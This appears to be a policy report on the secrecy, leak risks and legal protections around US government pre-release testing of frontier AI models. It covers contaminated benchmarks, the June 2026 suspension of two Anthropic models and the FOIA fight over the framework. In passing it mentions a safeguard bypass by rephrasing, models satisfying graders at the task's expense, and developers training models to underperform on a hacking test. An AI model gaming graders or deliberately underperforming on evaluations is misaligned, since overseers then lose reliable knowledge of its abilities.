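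OpenAI's access to the problems does not prove that it trained on them, since a company can use test questions only to measure its progress. But other companies did not have the same access, and outsiders comparing scores did not know this. They also had no practical way to check whether a verbal promise was kept.

Epoch's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems, which makes sense for mathematics because finding the answer is the hard part. Withholding answers would not protect a safeguard test, because the correct response to a harmful request is nearly always to refuse, and developers already know this.

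### From public benchmarks to government tests

None of these experiments used a government test. Most of the controlled experiments trained small open models on mathematics, reasoning or programming problems, so their gains of 10 to 20 points do not show how much a leak would raise a leading model's score on a hacking test. Public test items also circulate for years and can enter training data many times by accident, while a leaked government item might reach a single engineer, who would have to decide to use it.

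Long practical tasks may be harder to exploit, because a model that has memorised how to break into one target can fail if the testers change the target slightly. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 83.8% of a set of familiar programming tasks, but 68% after the researchers altered the requirements or starting code. The original score therefore reflected real skill as well as familiarity.

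In other respects a leak from a government test could do more damage, because the decision might depend on whether a score falls a few points above or below a threshold. For a safeguard test, the company might be able to add a filter that blocks the leaked requests and very similar ones, without training the model. That takes less work than teaching a model to solve a mathematics problem.

Outsiders would also find it much harder to notice that a model had seen leaked questions from a classified benchmark. Researchers were able to discover that ERNIE had reproduced benchmark questions because they had both the questions and the model. With a classified benchmark, only the agency could make that comparison, and it would have to suspect a leak first.

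### Who gains from early results

Leaked results can be valuable until officials act on them or publish them. They come too late to help the tested developer cheat on that test, but they give it time to lobby officials, prepare a fix or change its release date. If the developer was due to receive the results as authorised feedback, it gains only the time between the leak and the official report.

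A rival learns from a leak what the other company's model can do and roughly when it will appear. Release timing matters a great deal in this industry. Singh and colleagues noted that a Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took first place a day later. They thought this pace was plausible only if companies had several versions ready. A company with several versions ready could use a leaked date to release its own model first, or to wait until it had something better.

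An investor can profit from a leak without understanding the test. They only need to learn before other investors that a model has done unexpectedly well or badly, or that the government is about to restrict it.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on one finding about a model. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable on June 9, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking requests, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

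The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the two models, and the company concluded it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone. The directive did not explain the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

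The finding behind it apparently came from Amazon, which has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and also sells rival models. According to media reports cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and found they could get information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Amazon then took the finding to the White House, though some reports suggest it told Anthropic first.

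People with access to the same facts disagreed about how serious they were. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

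The case involved no known leak of government testing information. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also stressed that the decision did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold. But if a disputed report from a private company could get two products taken off the market, an official finding that a model had failed a government test presumably could too.

A few days' warning would have been useful to several people. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls after reviewing the security concerns. Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). With earlier and fuller notice, Anthropic might have built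 the filter before the order and avoided more than two weeks without its best models. Officials had given it some warning by trying to persuade it to pause the release, but that is different from knowing what they had found or planned to do.

The company could also have started lobbying earlier. It sent senior technical staff to Washington only after the directive arrived. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while other officials and business leaders competed to influence the outcome. In such a process, a company that knows the finding first can reach decision-makers before its opponents do.

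A rival with the same warning could have been ready to approach Anthropic's customers on Friday evening. Anthropic was still a private company, but an investor could have traded shares in Amazon, which is public. According to Roytburg, Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. The directive came after the stock market had closed, so anyone who knew about it that morning would have had most of a trading day to trade before the public found out. None of these accounts alleges that anyone used the information this way.

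### After the flotation

Anthropic was already preparing to go public when the directive arrived. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after going public, and it revised the estimate during the suspension. Its central figure rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, for reasons it considered unrelated to the suspension. Its pessimistic figure, which it gave a 10% chance of being too high, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. It also lowered the chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%.

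When Commerce lifted the order, the pessimistic figure recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's estimates, not market prices, but they suggest that knowing early about the suspension or its end would have been most valuable to someone betting on a bad outcome.

The company warned investors in its prospectus that similar government action could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

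Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. News that moved the share price by 1% would change that value by about $17.5 billion. A government finding that led to another suspension could plausibly have a much larger effect.

An official who learns that an upcoming Claude model has done badly in a test can therefore now bet directly against Anthropic's shares, though insider-trading law may forbid it. Google and Microsoft were already public companies, but a single test result would normally matter less to their shares because they have large businesses besides AI, while Anthropic depends much more heavily on its models.

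Such an advantage lasts until the public learns the result. Publication is optional, so officials could know about a serious weakness for weeks before investors do, or investors might never hear of it.

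## How much of a test should be secret

The more of a test an agency publishes, the less its officials can leak. Each part it keeps secret must be guarded and gives companies a reason to cultivate the officials who know it. Most critics of the American framework accept that the test items should stay confidential, but they object to the secrecy around the standard, the process and the outcomes.

### The case for secrecy

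Developers could game a test they had seen by training on its items, which can raise a model's score much more than its ability. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, expects that a benchmark would "be gamed almost immediately" if it exposed its prompts, attack methods or detailed scoring rubrics. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, concedes this despite opposing much of the framework's secrecy.

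Test items can also help attackers. A realistic hacking item may describe a working attack on software that people still use. A biological item may show which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, since a model's help would matter most there. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) is hostile to the framework as a whole but accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

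A third argument for secrecy is that tests reveal what the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits officials can and cannot spot. If a leaked benchmark contained 40 ways of breaking into a network, a foreign intelligence service would know to look for a method that wasn't among them.

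The administration has said little publicly about its reasons for secrecy. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. A spokesperson added, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". In that remark, the spokesperson claimed a right to withhold unclassified material but didn't identify any harm from releasing it.

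### The case for publication

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review it. Otherwise a company may plan a release and sign up customers before discovering that its model must be reviewed.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators applied the same argument to customers and allies. They warned that buyers who cannot predict when the US government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, but did not show that the suspension caused the rise.

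Secrecy also prevents the public from checking for favouritism. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether a decision followed it, and an agency that had treated every company fairly would have trouble proving it. Londoño argues that this secrecy invites suspicion, because an approval can look like cronyism and a refusal like a political grudge.

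Londoño also thinks that testing is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that secrecy defeats this purpose. This objection is less persuasive for a test meant mainly to warn the operators of power grids and banks, since they can benefit from a private warning. It is a good objection if the government or the company then presents the test as a reason for everyone else to trust the model.

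Hickok objects mainly to the lack of oversight. The executive order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on Congress's behalf. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or checks vehicle safety, it publishes criteria, invites comments or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok adds that developers without security clearances may not learn how their own models scored. That would create a leak risk, because a tester might be tempted to describe a classified finding to the uncleared engineer who has to fix the problem.

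Finally, secrecy makes private access to officials more valuable. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft framework, they asked that developers be allowed to keep A/B testing, in which a company gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House agreed. The request may well have been reasonable, but a smaller developer could not ask for changes to a document it had never seen.

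The threshold raises the same difficulty. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order uses that phrase only about assessments, so Axios may have applied it too broadly. If Axios is right, one company could lawfully learn the threshold while its rival had to guess.

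### Publishing the standard and withholding the items

Tillipman proposes publishing a common testing method and keeping the test items confidential. CAISI would run the public standard, and the NSA would put classified details about threats in a confidential annex. The standard would have to be clear enough for developers, their competitors, Congress and the courts to understand what a designation means. Driving tests work similarly. Learners know which manoeuvres to practise and how many mistakes they can make, but not the exact route.

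Tillipman also proposes that the government accredit outside assessors, so that no single institution has early access to every advanced model. Any one leak would then probably expose fewer companies. But more people would hold test items, some of them at private firms, so the chance of a leak somewhere might rise.

De Mooy proposes a similar division based on export controls. For decades, the American government published the technical limits at which its controls applied, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of computer hardware. Companies could work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Under the proposal, AI developers would learn from a public screen whether to expect a review, and officials would then run classified tests.

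The comparison works best when a company can measure the relevant property and cannot easily fake it. An encryption key has a definite length, and knowing the legal limit does not help a company disguise a long key as a short one. But a developer that knew the threshold on a hacking test might train its model to do worse on the test while keeping its ability to hack.

Companies can also design products to fit just under a public limit. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips and so fell outside the rules. The government tightened the rules a year later. Public limits therefore need regular updating, but the new chips were slower in the way the government had chosen to restrict, and everyone could see what Nvidia had done.

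The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵, a tenth as many. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, which they can't do for the finished model's test scores.

The amount of computing used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. De Mooy points out that developers can stay just below a compute limit, and that better algorithms achieve more with the same computing. Further training can also give a finished model new abilities at little cost. De Mooy would therefore use compute only to decide which models need a closer look, and would also test for dangerous abilities and check for later changes. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts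 the executive order's classified benchmark with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act.

Besides the threshold, De Mooy proposes review procedures that would not reveal any test items. Each review would have a maximum length, and the company could release its model when time ran out unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Each decision would come with written reasons, and the company could appeal to another authority.

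### Criteria, items and results

Test criteria include both general rules and detailed marking schemes, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for the marking schemes. An agency can safely publish the abilities it tests if it describes them broadly. For example, it can announce that the requests it uses to test safeguards may be in any language, without listing the languages it uses, so that a company has to make its safeguards work in all of them.

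The agency can also publish what counts as success, such as breaking into a target without human help. It should keep step-by-step grading rules secret while the test is in use, because models can learn to satisfy a grader at the expense of the task, as Kimi K3.1 did.

A description of the ability being tested would be more useful to honest developers than a numerical threshold. A threshold of 50 tasks out of 100 means little to a developer who does not know how hard the tasks are, but it could help one who has learned its own score to aim just below the line. If the government instead announced that it would designate any model able to take over a well-maintained company network without human help, a developer could build its own test of that ability. Officials could still keep the exact cut-off secret, although developers whose models were close to it would remain uncertain.

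The argument about detection is fairly weak when applied to thresholds. The benchmark measures what a model can do, so the threshold mainly shows which abilities worry officials. It might reveal something about the country's defences if, for example, officials were unconcerned about models that could exploit one particular type of flaw. That sort of detail would fit well in Tillipman's annex.

All three arguments for secrecy are convincing for test items in current use, but they weaken with time for some items. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, an item based on that flaw gives attackers little help. If the agency has also retired the item, nobody can game it, and publishing it would let outside researchers check whether it was a good test. Biological items are different because no software update can make the information harmless. An item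 based on a flaw known only to the government also needs protection for as long as the government has a good reason to keep the flaw secret.

The case for secrecy is weakest for results. A final score usually comes too late to help a company cheat on the same test. Technical findings can help attackers, so the agency should withhold them until the developer has fixed the weaknesses they describe. A full report might also reveal which attacks the testers did not consider.

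These are reasons to withhold technical details, but not the outcome of a review. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes every year, and promptly announce any restriction with its reasons. With so few developers taking part, readers could probably match some of the annual figures to a company, so it would be simpler to publish each outcome when the model is released. Before then, the company has a legitimate interest in keeping the review private, because the review is a clue to its release plans.

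CAISI published its assessment of DeepSeek, so the government has not always considered results too sensitive to release. But if officials published unfavourable findings only about foreign models, the public could not tell whether American models had done better.

### The Protect Democracy case

The main legal dispute over this secrecy concerns the framework, not the test items. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the complete text of the framework, among other records, within 20 business days.

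It sued on September 1, a few days before that period ended. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order expedited processing, and TechRadar reported that the group wanted the unclassified framework by September 30. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complained mainly that the executive branch was choosing, without legislation, which companies could release models and which customers could use them.

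A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Some of the published criticism comes from people close to the case. De Mooy's and Hickok's articles appeared on Tech Policy Press, whose editor, Justin Hendrix, submitted a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's request for an injunction.

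In mid-September the government released the 132 heavily redacted pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that making such rules in secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The records contained no evidence of corruption, but too little of the text was legible to rule it out.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and in a court filing on September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework itself, the terms on which companies join the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the government's legal authority. It did not specifically ask for the benchmarks or the threshold, so even a complete victory would probably leave most of the test criteria secret.

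On October 30 the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account. It summarises the government's letter and its Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny is a minor site, but The Information also saw the letter and confirmed the refusal. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages.

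| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying approved trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The dates suggest that officials were approving trusted partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. On June 26, the day after the first message, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited set of partners and OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

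Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and no later step in the case appears to be public.

### The exemptions the government claimed

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or may consider only parts of it classified.

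Even when part of a record is exempt, the agency must normally release any other part that it can reasonably separate. The government said it could not separate anything in the 60 pages. This seems unlikely for the framework, because the public executive order already sets out the framework's main terms.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to send the government technical information about cyber threats and shields what they send from disclosure requests. The Act does not obviously cover a framework that officials wrote. It might cover some material that companies submitted, but a list of customers is not obviously threat information either.

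Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give the government. The government said it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. This is its most convincing claim, since a rival could use the names to win business. But the government could still publish the criteria for choosing partners. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 and found no published rules on eligibility.

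Exemption 5 protects certain privileged communications within the government. The letter relied on privileges for communications with the president and close advisers, officials' discussions before they make a decision, and legal advice. All three fit the draft executive order well, but the privilege for discussions before a decision fits the framework less well, because courts generally do not let agencies use it to hide policies they have adopted. The presidential privilege is broader and can cover final documents, so the government might still win on that ground.

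The draft order is also the only record the government identified on its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so withholding it leaves the public without any of the government's legal reasoning.

Similar disputes can last for years. In November 2022, a Cato Institute researcher asked the Justice Department for its legal analysis of a possible central bank digital currency. The department eventually refused, citing privileges for internal deliberation and legal advice. The Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026) reports that the resulting lawsuit was dismissed four years after the request, with the analysis still secret.

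These exemptions let an agency refuse a request for a record, but other rules determine whether an official breaks the law by giving the same record to a company.

### Letters from Congress

The five senators wrote to the administration on August 3, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know what standards the government uses to restrict a model, which officials decide, and whether independent experts can help design the benchmarks.

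Among other questions, the senators asked how officials would treat developers with comparable models consistently and how they would protect confidential business information when a company challenged a decision. They also asked how the administration records the changes it informally asks companies to make to their models. Without such records, an investigator would find it hard to tell an authorised conversation with a company from a private favour. The senators wanted Congress to replace the arrangement with a public framework in law.

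No reply appears to have become public. On October 6, two other Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to the administration about the industry's influence on the framework, which was still secret (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). They accused the administration of "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs", according to a Warren news release carried by Targeted News Service. No reply to that letter appears to be public either.

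The administration may find later requests harder to ignore. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will control the committees and their subpoenas from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies and the White House's ties to industry among the subjects that lawmakers have promised to investigate. The Freedom of Information Act does not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, so a committee could demand the seven-page framework even if Protect Democracy loses its case. The White House could still claim executive privilege.

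## How testing information differs from procurement data

Procurement law has some of the most detailed American rules against officials passing evaluation data to companies. The main one, the Procurement Integrity Act, protects bids and the agency's material for judging them while the government chooses a contractor. A tester's scoring plan can closely resemble a buyer's, and either would help a company that saw it early. But the Act applies only when the government is buying something, and an agency normally isn't doing so when it tests a model under a voluntary agreement.

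### Operation Ill Wind and the Boeing tankers

In 1986 the FBI and Navy investigators opened Operation Ill Wind, an inquiry into consultants who paid Pentagon officials for inside information about defence contracts and sold it to companies that wanted the work. The inquiry became public in June 1988, and the Procurement Integrity Act became law that November. Prosecutors later charged more than 60 contractors, consultants and officials. Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, pleaded guilty to bribery in 1991. Congress largely rewrote the Act in 1996.

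The best-known later case involved Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who negotiated with Boeing over a fleet of refuelling tankers while arranging a job there. Druyun admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift" to the company. She also admitted giving Boeing what she believed was a competitor's confidential pricing data. In 2004 a court sentenced her to nine months in prison.

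She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to break conflict-of-interest law, though, not to breaching the Procurement Integrity Act. Job negotiations leave a record of emails and dates, so they may be easier to prove than what an official said about a price.

### What the Act forbids

The Procurement Integrity Act (41 U.S.C. 2101–2107) protects two categories of nonpublic information. Contractor bid or proposal information is what a company submits with a bid, such as its costs, labour rates and any techniques it has marked as proprietary. Source selection information is what the agency prepares to judge the bids. The statute lists nine kinds, including technical evaluation plans, the evaluations themselves, rankings of bidders and the reports of selection panels.

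The head of the agency, a delegate or the contracting officer (the official who can sign contracts for the government) may also protect any other material that the agency prepares for judging bids. They do this by deciding, case by case, that disclosure would endanger the procurement, and by marking the material.

A current or former official who had access to either category through the job may not knowingly disclose it before the agency awards the contract. The same ban covers people who act for the government or advise it on the purchase, such as consultants. The U.S. Code also forbids anyone to knowingly obtain the information before the award, so a company that asks for a leak can be liable along with the official. Private-sector employees who join an agency under one federal exchange programme may not disclose the information for three years after they leave.

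An official who accidentally sends a ranking to the wrong address has probably not disclosed it "knowingly", and so has not broken the Act. The Act also allows officials to meet bidders one at a time and companies to show their own bids to anyone. Agencies may share protected information with Congress, inspectors general, other federal agencies and anyone else agency rules authorise to receive it.

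The Act also restricts officials from taking jobs with bidders and contractors. If a bidder raises the possibility of employment with an official who is working personally and substantially on a purchase above a set value, the official must promptly report the contact in writing to a supervisor and an ethics official, and then either reject the idea or withdraw from the purchase. After a contract worth more than $10 million, officials in certain roles may not accept pay from the contractor for a year. Those roles include the contracting officer, the members of the evaluation board, the head of a technical evaluation team and the programme manager. The ban does not cover pay from a division of the company that makes different products.

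The U.S. Code also sets the penalties. Someone who trades protected information for anything of value, or uses it to get or give a competitive advantage in the award, faces up to five years in prison. The Attorney General can also sue over any breach, whatever the motive, including a breach of the job rules. For each violation, an individual may have to pay up to $50,000 and an organisation up to $500,000, plus twice the value of any payment for the prohibited conduct. The agency can discipline its employee, cancel the competition or start proceedings to bar the company from future contracts. In serious cases it can rescind the contract and recover what it has spent.

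### The rewritten regulation

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying, explains how agencies should apply the Act. The Trump administration is rewriting the whole regulation, but the procurement integrity rules are still in section 3.104. The older version, *3.104-3 Statutory and related prohibitions, restrictions, and requirements*, has the same bans under the same number, so references in older guidance are still correct.

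In *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025), the law firm Schwabe described the September 2025 changes to Part 3, which includes that section, as mostly minor. The Commerce Department (2025), which includes CAISI, adopted the new text effective January 15, 2026. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, adopted it effective February 1 through its *Class Deviation*.

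These are interim versions. In June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed a permanent Part 3 that keeps the statutory restrictions and the section number, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026). Contract clause numbers may begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). By September the Council had released eight of its 12 planned proposals, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026). On November 9 a White House budget official said the overhaul was still "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). The Council does not appear to have issued a final Part 3.

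Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes another proposal, under which any FAR section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the Council renewed it. The Act's bans would remain in force because they are statutory, but some of the Council's interpretations of them might expire.

One of those interpretations, in the new text published as *FAR Overhaul*, is that general scientific or technical work with broad application does not normally count as taking part in a procurement, even if the work later becomes part of one. So a CAISI scientist who devised a way to measure hacking ability would probably not have to report a developer's job offer under the Act, even if the Army later used the method to choose between that developer and a rival. The exclusion does not affect the ban on disclosure, which depends on what the official had access to.

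### Applying the Act to a voluntary test

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased OpenAI model under its agreement with the company, and a tester deliberately gives the scoring plan to a friend at Google. The tester is a federal official and got the plan through the job, which meets one part of the Act but not the others.

The Act defines a procurement as an agency's acquisition of goods or services from outside the government, through competitive procedures and a contract, with money Congress has appropriated. OpenAI is letting CAISI examine the model rather than acquire it, and as far as is publicly known is not charging for this. CAISI does spend public money on the test, but mainly on its own staff and computers.

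Testing also involves no bid, which is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the statute. Several items on its list would otherwise describe testing information fairly well. Test criteria resemble a technical evaluation plan, results resemble a technical evaluation, and a safeguard design resembles a proprietary technique. But the statute covers an agency's material only if it was prepared to evaluate a bid or proposal, and a company's secrets only if they were submitted in connection with one. Marking CAISI's scoring plan "source selection information" would not help, because even the catch-all category covers only material for judging bids.

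OpenAI and Google are commercial rivals, but they don't compete for anything CAISI awards. Any number of models can pass a test that compares each one with a fixed threshold, and a developer may not want its model to become a covered frontier model.

Finally, CAISI awards no contract in a voluntary test. The Act's ban lasts until a contract is awarded, so here it would have no end date. A leak also could not give Google an advantage in winning a contract, which is one of the two grounds for a prison sentence. A payment by Google for the plan would satisfy the other ground, but only if the Act protected the plan.

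The Act would not necessarily protect test information even if the testing involved a contract. If CAISI held a competition to hire a firm to write test items, the Act would protect the firms' prices and CAISI's ranking of the firms until CAISI chose a winner. It would not cover the items the winner then wrote, which would be far more useful to a developer.

### Different purposes and remedies

The Act's limits make sense for purchasing. Its purpose is to let companies compete fairly for public money, and much procurement information loses its value once the agency has chosen a supplier. Testing information does not follow this pattern, as the table shows.

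| | Procurement information | Testing information |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing a supplier on fair terms | Learning what a model can do and whether its safeguards work |
| Companies involved | Usually several, competing for one contract | One at a time, though rivals may face the same test |
| How long it stays sensitive | Mainly until the award, though some trade secrets last longer | Results until publication or repair; criteria and items while the agency uses them |
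| Legitimate feedback | Discussions with bidders before the award and explanations afterwards | Advice throughout the test, so that the developer can fix weaknesses |
| Remedy for an injured company | A bid protest, which can reopen the award | No equivalent |

Government buyers can discuss a proposal's weaknesses with the company that submitted it, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires them to be completely impartial. General ethics rules also require testers to be impartial, but a company would struggle to show that testers had given a rival more help.

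A company that loses a contract because of a leak can file a bid protest, a formal objection to the award, with the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims. In 2005, after Druyun's admissions, GAO upheld protests by Lockheed Martin and other companies about Air Force contracts she had influenced.

Under the U.S. Code, a company can base a protest on a breach of the Act only if it reported its evidence to the agency within 14 days of discovering the possible breach. The company must first learn of the leak, which may be difficult. Under the FAR Council's proposed changes, an agency reviewing a protest above the contracting officer's level could show the company redacted copies of its own technical evaluation and the final decision. Schwabe reports that the Council wants agencies to decide such protests in 35 days, and that GAO protests typically take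 more than 100.

A developer whose test results leak has no contract award to challenge. Its agreement with CAISI might provide some remedy, but the terms are not public. It could complain to an inspector general or refuse to take part in future tests, but a rival would still have the leaked information. A company that fell behind because a competitor had seen the test items would be in an even weaker position, since its own secrets had not leaked and it might never learn of the disclosure.

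### USAi and military trials

Testing and buying are becoming less clearly separate. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the federal government. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI systems and decide which to adopt. CAISI will help GSA evaluate the systems' security and their performance in everyday government work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

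The agreement also covers guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments". Here the phrase seems to mean checks before an agency starts using a system, which could be long after the developer releases it. NIST did not say that CAISI would give GSA its results from unreleased models.

CAISI's staff could write such guidelines without counting as participants in any particular purchase, because the FAR excludes broad technical work. If GSA asked them to score products in a competition, the Act would protect those scores until the award. The same staff might also hold scores from a voluntary test of a bidder's next model, and the Act would not protect those.

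Military buyers can move from a trial to a purchase more directly. In a commercial solutions opening, the Defense Department describes a need, invites companies to propose commercial products to meet it, and can buy the ones it likes. The department's rules expressly treat these openings as procurements, so the Act protects scores officials prepare for judging the proposals.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies also obtain advanced AI through agreements that the FAR does not govern. One example is the Defense Department's $200 million prototype agreement with OpenAI from June 2025. Congress has separately applied the Procurement Integrity Act to the military's prototype agreements, so using one does not by itself allow officials to leak information.

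Protection is weaker when the military tries a product before deciding to buy anything. Suppose a command tests three models during a spring exercise and opens a competition in autumn. An officer who told one developer that summer how its rivals had done would probably not have disclosed source selection information, because the scores were not prepared for judging proposals. Such trials are plausible, since GAO found that companies sometimes bring AI products to agencies that have not set a specific requirement for them.

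### Tillipman's three routes to a condition of sale

Agencies have good reason to use test results from CAISI or the NSA. GAO listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the main difficulties officials at five agencies faced when buying AI. Tillipman adds that purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test environments and classified information to judge an advanced model's hacking ability themselves. A developer that has completed the government's review can therefore use it as a credential, even if no rule requires one.

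Tillipman describes three ways voluntary testing could become a condition of selling to the government. One is for Congress to require it by statute, as it did with accessible technology. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy products that people with disabilities could use. Vendors began documenting their products' accessibility, and private customers came to expect the same evidence.

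The president could instead start with an executive order. The White House budget office would turn it into guidance for agencies, which would then write that guidance into their contracts. FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, began as budget office guidance. Companies soon needed it in practice to sell cloud services to agencies, and Congress later put it into law.

Even without a new rule, an agency could pressure companies to take part in the tests by giving bidders credit for it, or a large contractor could demand that its AI supplier take part. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this pressure because it would be spread across many separate contracts.

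Participation can be a minimum requirement for bidding or an advantage in the scoring. Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage often has more effect at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate.

The choice would also affect which leaks violate the Act. If a selection panel gives each bidder points for its model's test performance, the panel's scores are source selection information. If an agency instead accepts bids only for models that the NSA has already reviewed, the Act would probably not protect the NSA's criteria, because the NSA did not prepare them to judge anyone's bid. Knowing those criteria might still help a company become eligible. Similarly, Tillipman expects that a bid protest could challenge the terms of the solicitation (the agency's request for bids) but not necessarily the classified benchmark behind them.

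Agencies also test models after buying them. In June 2026 GSA proposed a contract clause that would have let the government withhold its test data and methods from the contractor, unless it used them to terminate the contract because the contractor had failed to fix a breach of the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, acknowledged the concern that companies might build models to pass a specific test, but asked GSA to give contractors a general description of the benchmarks when they signed.

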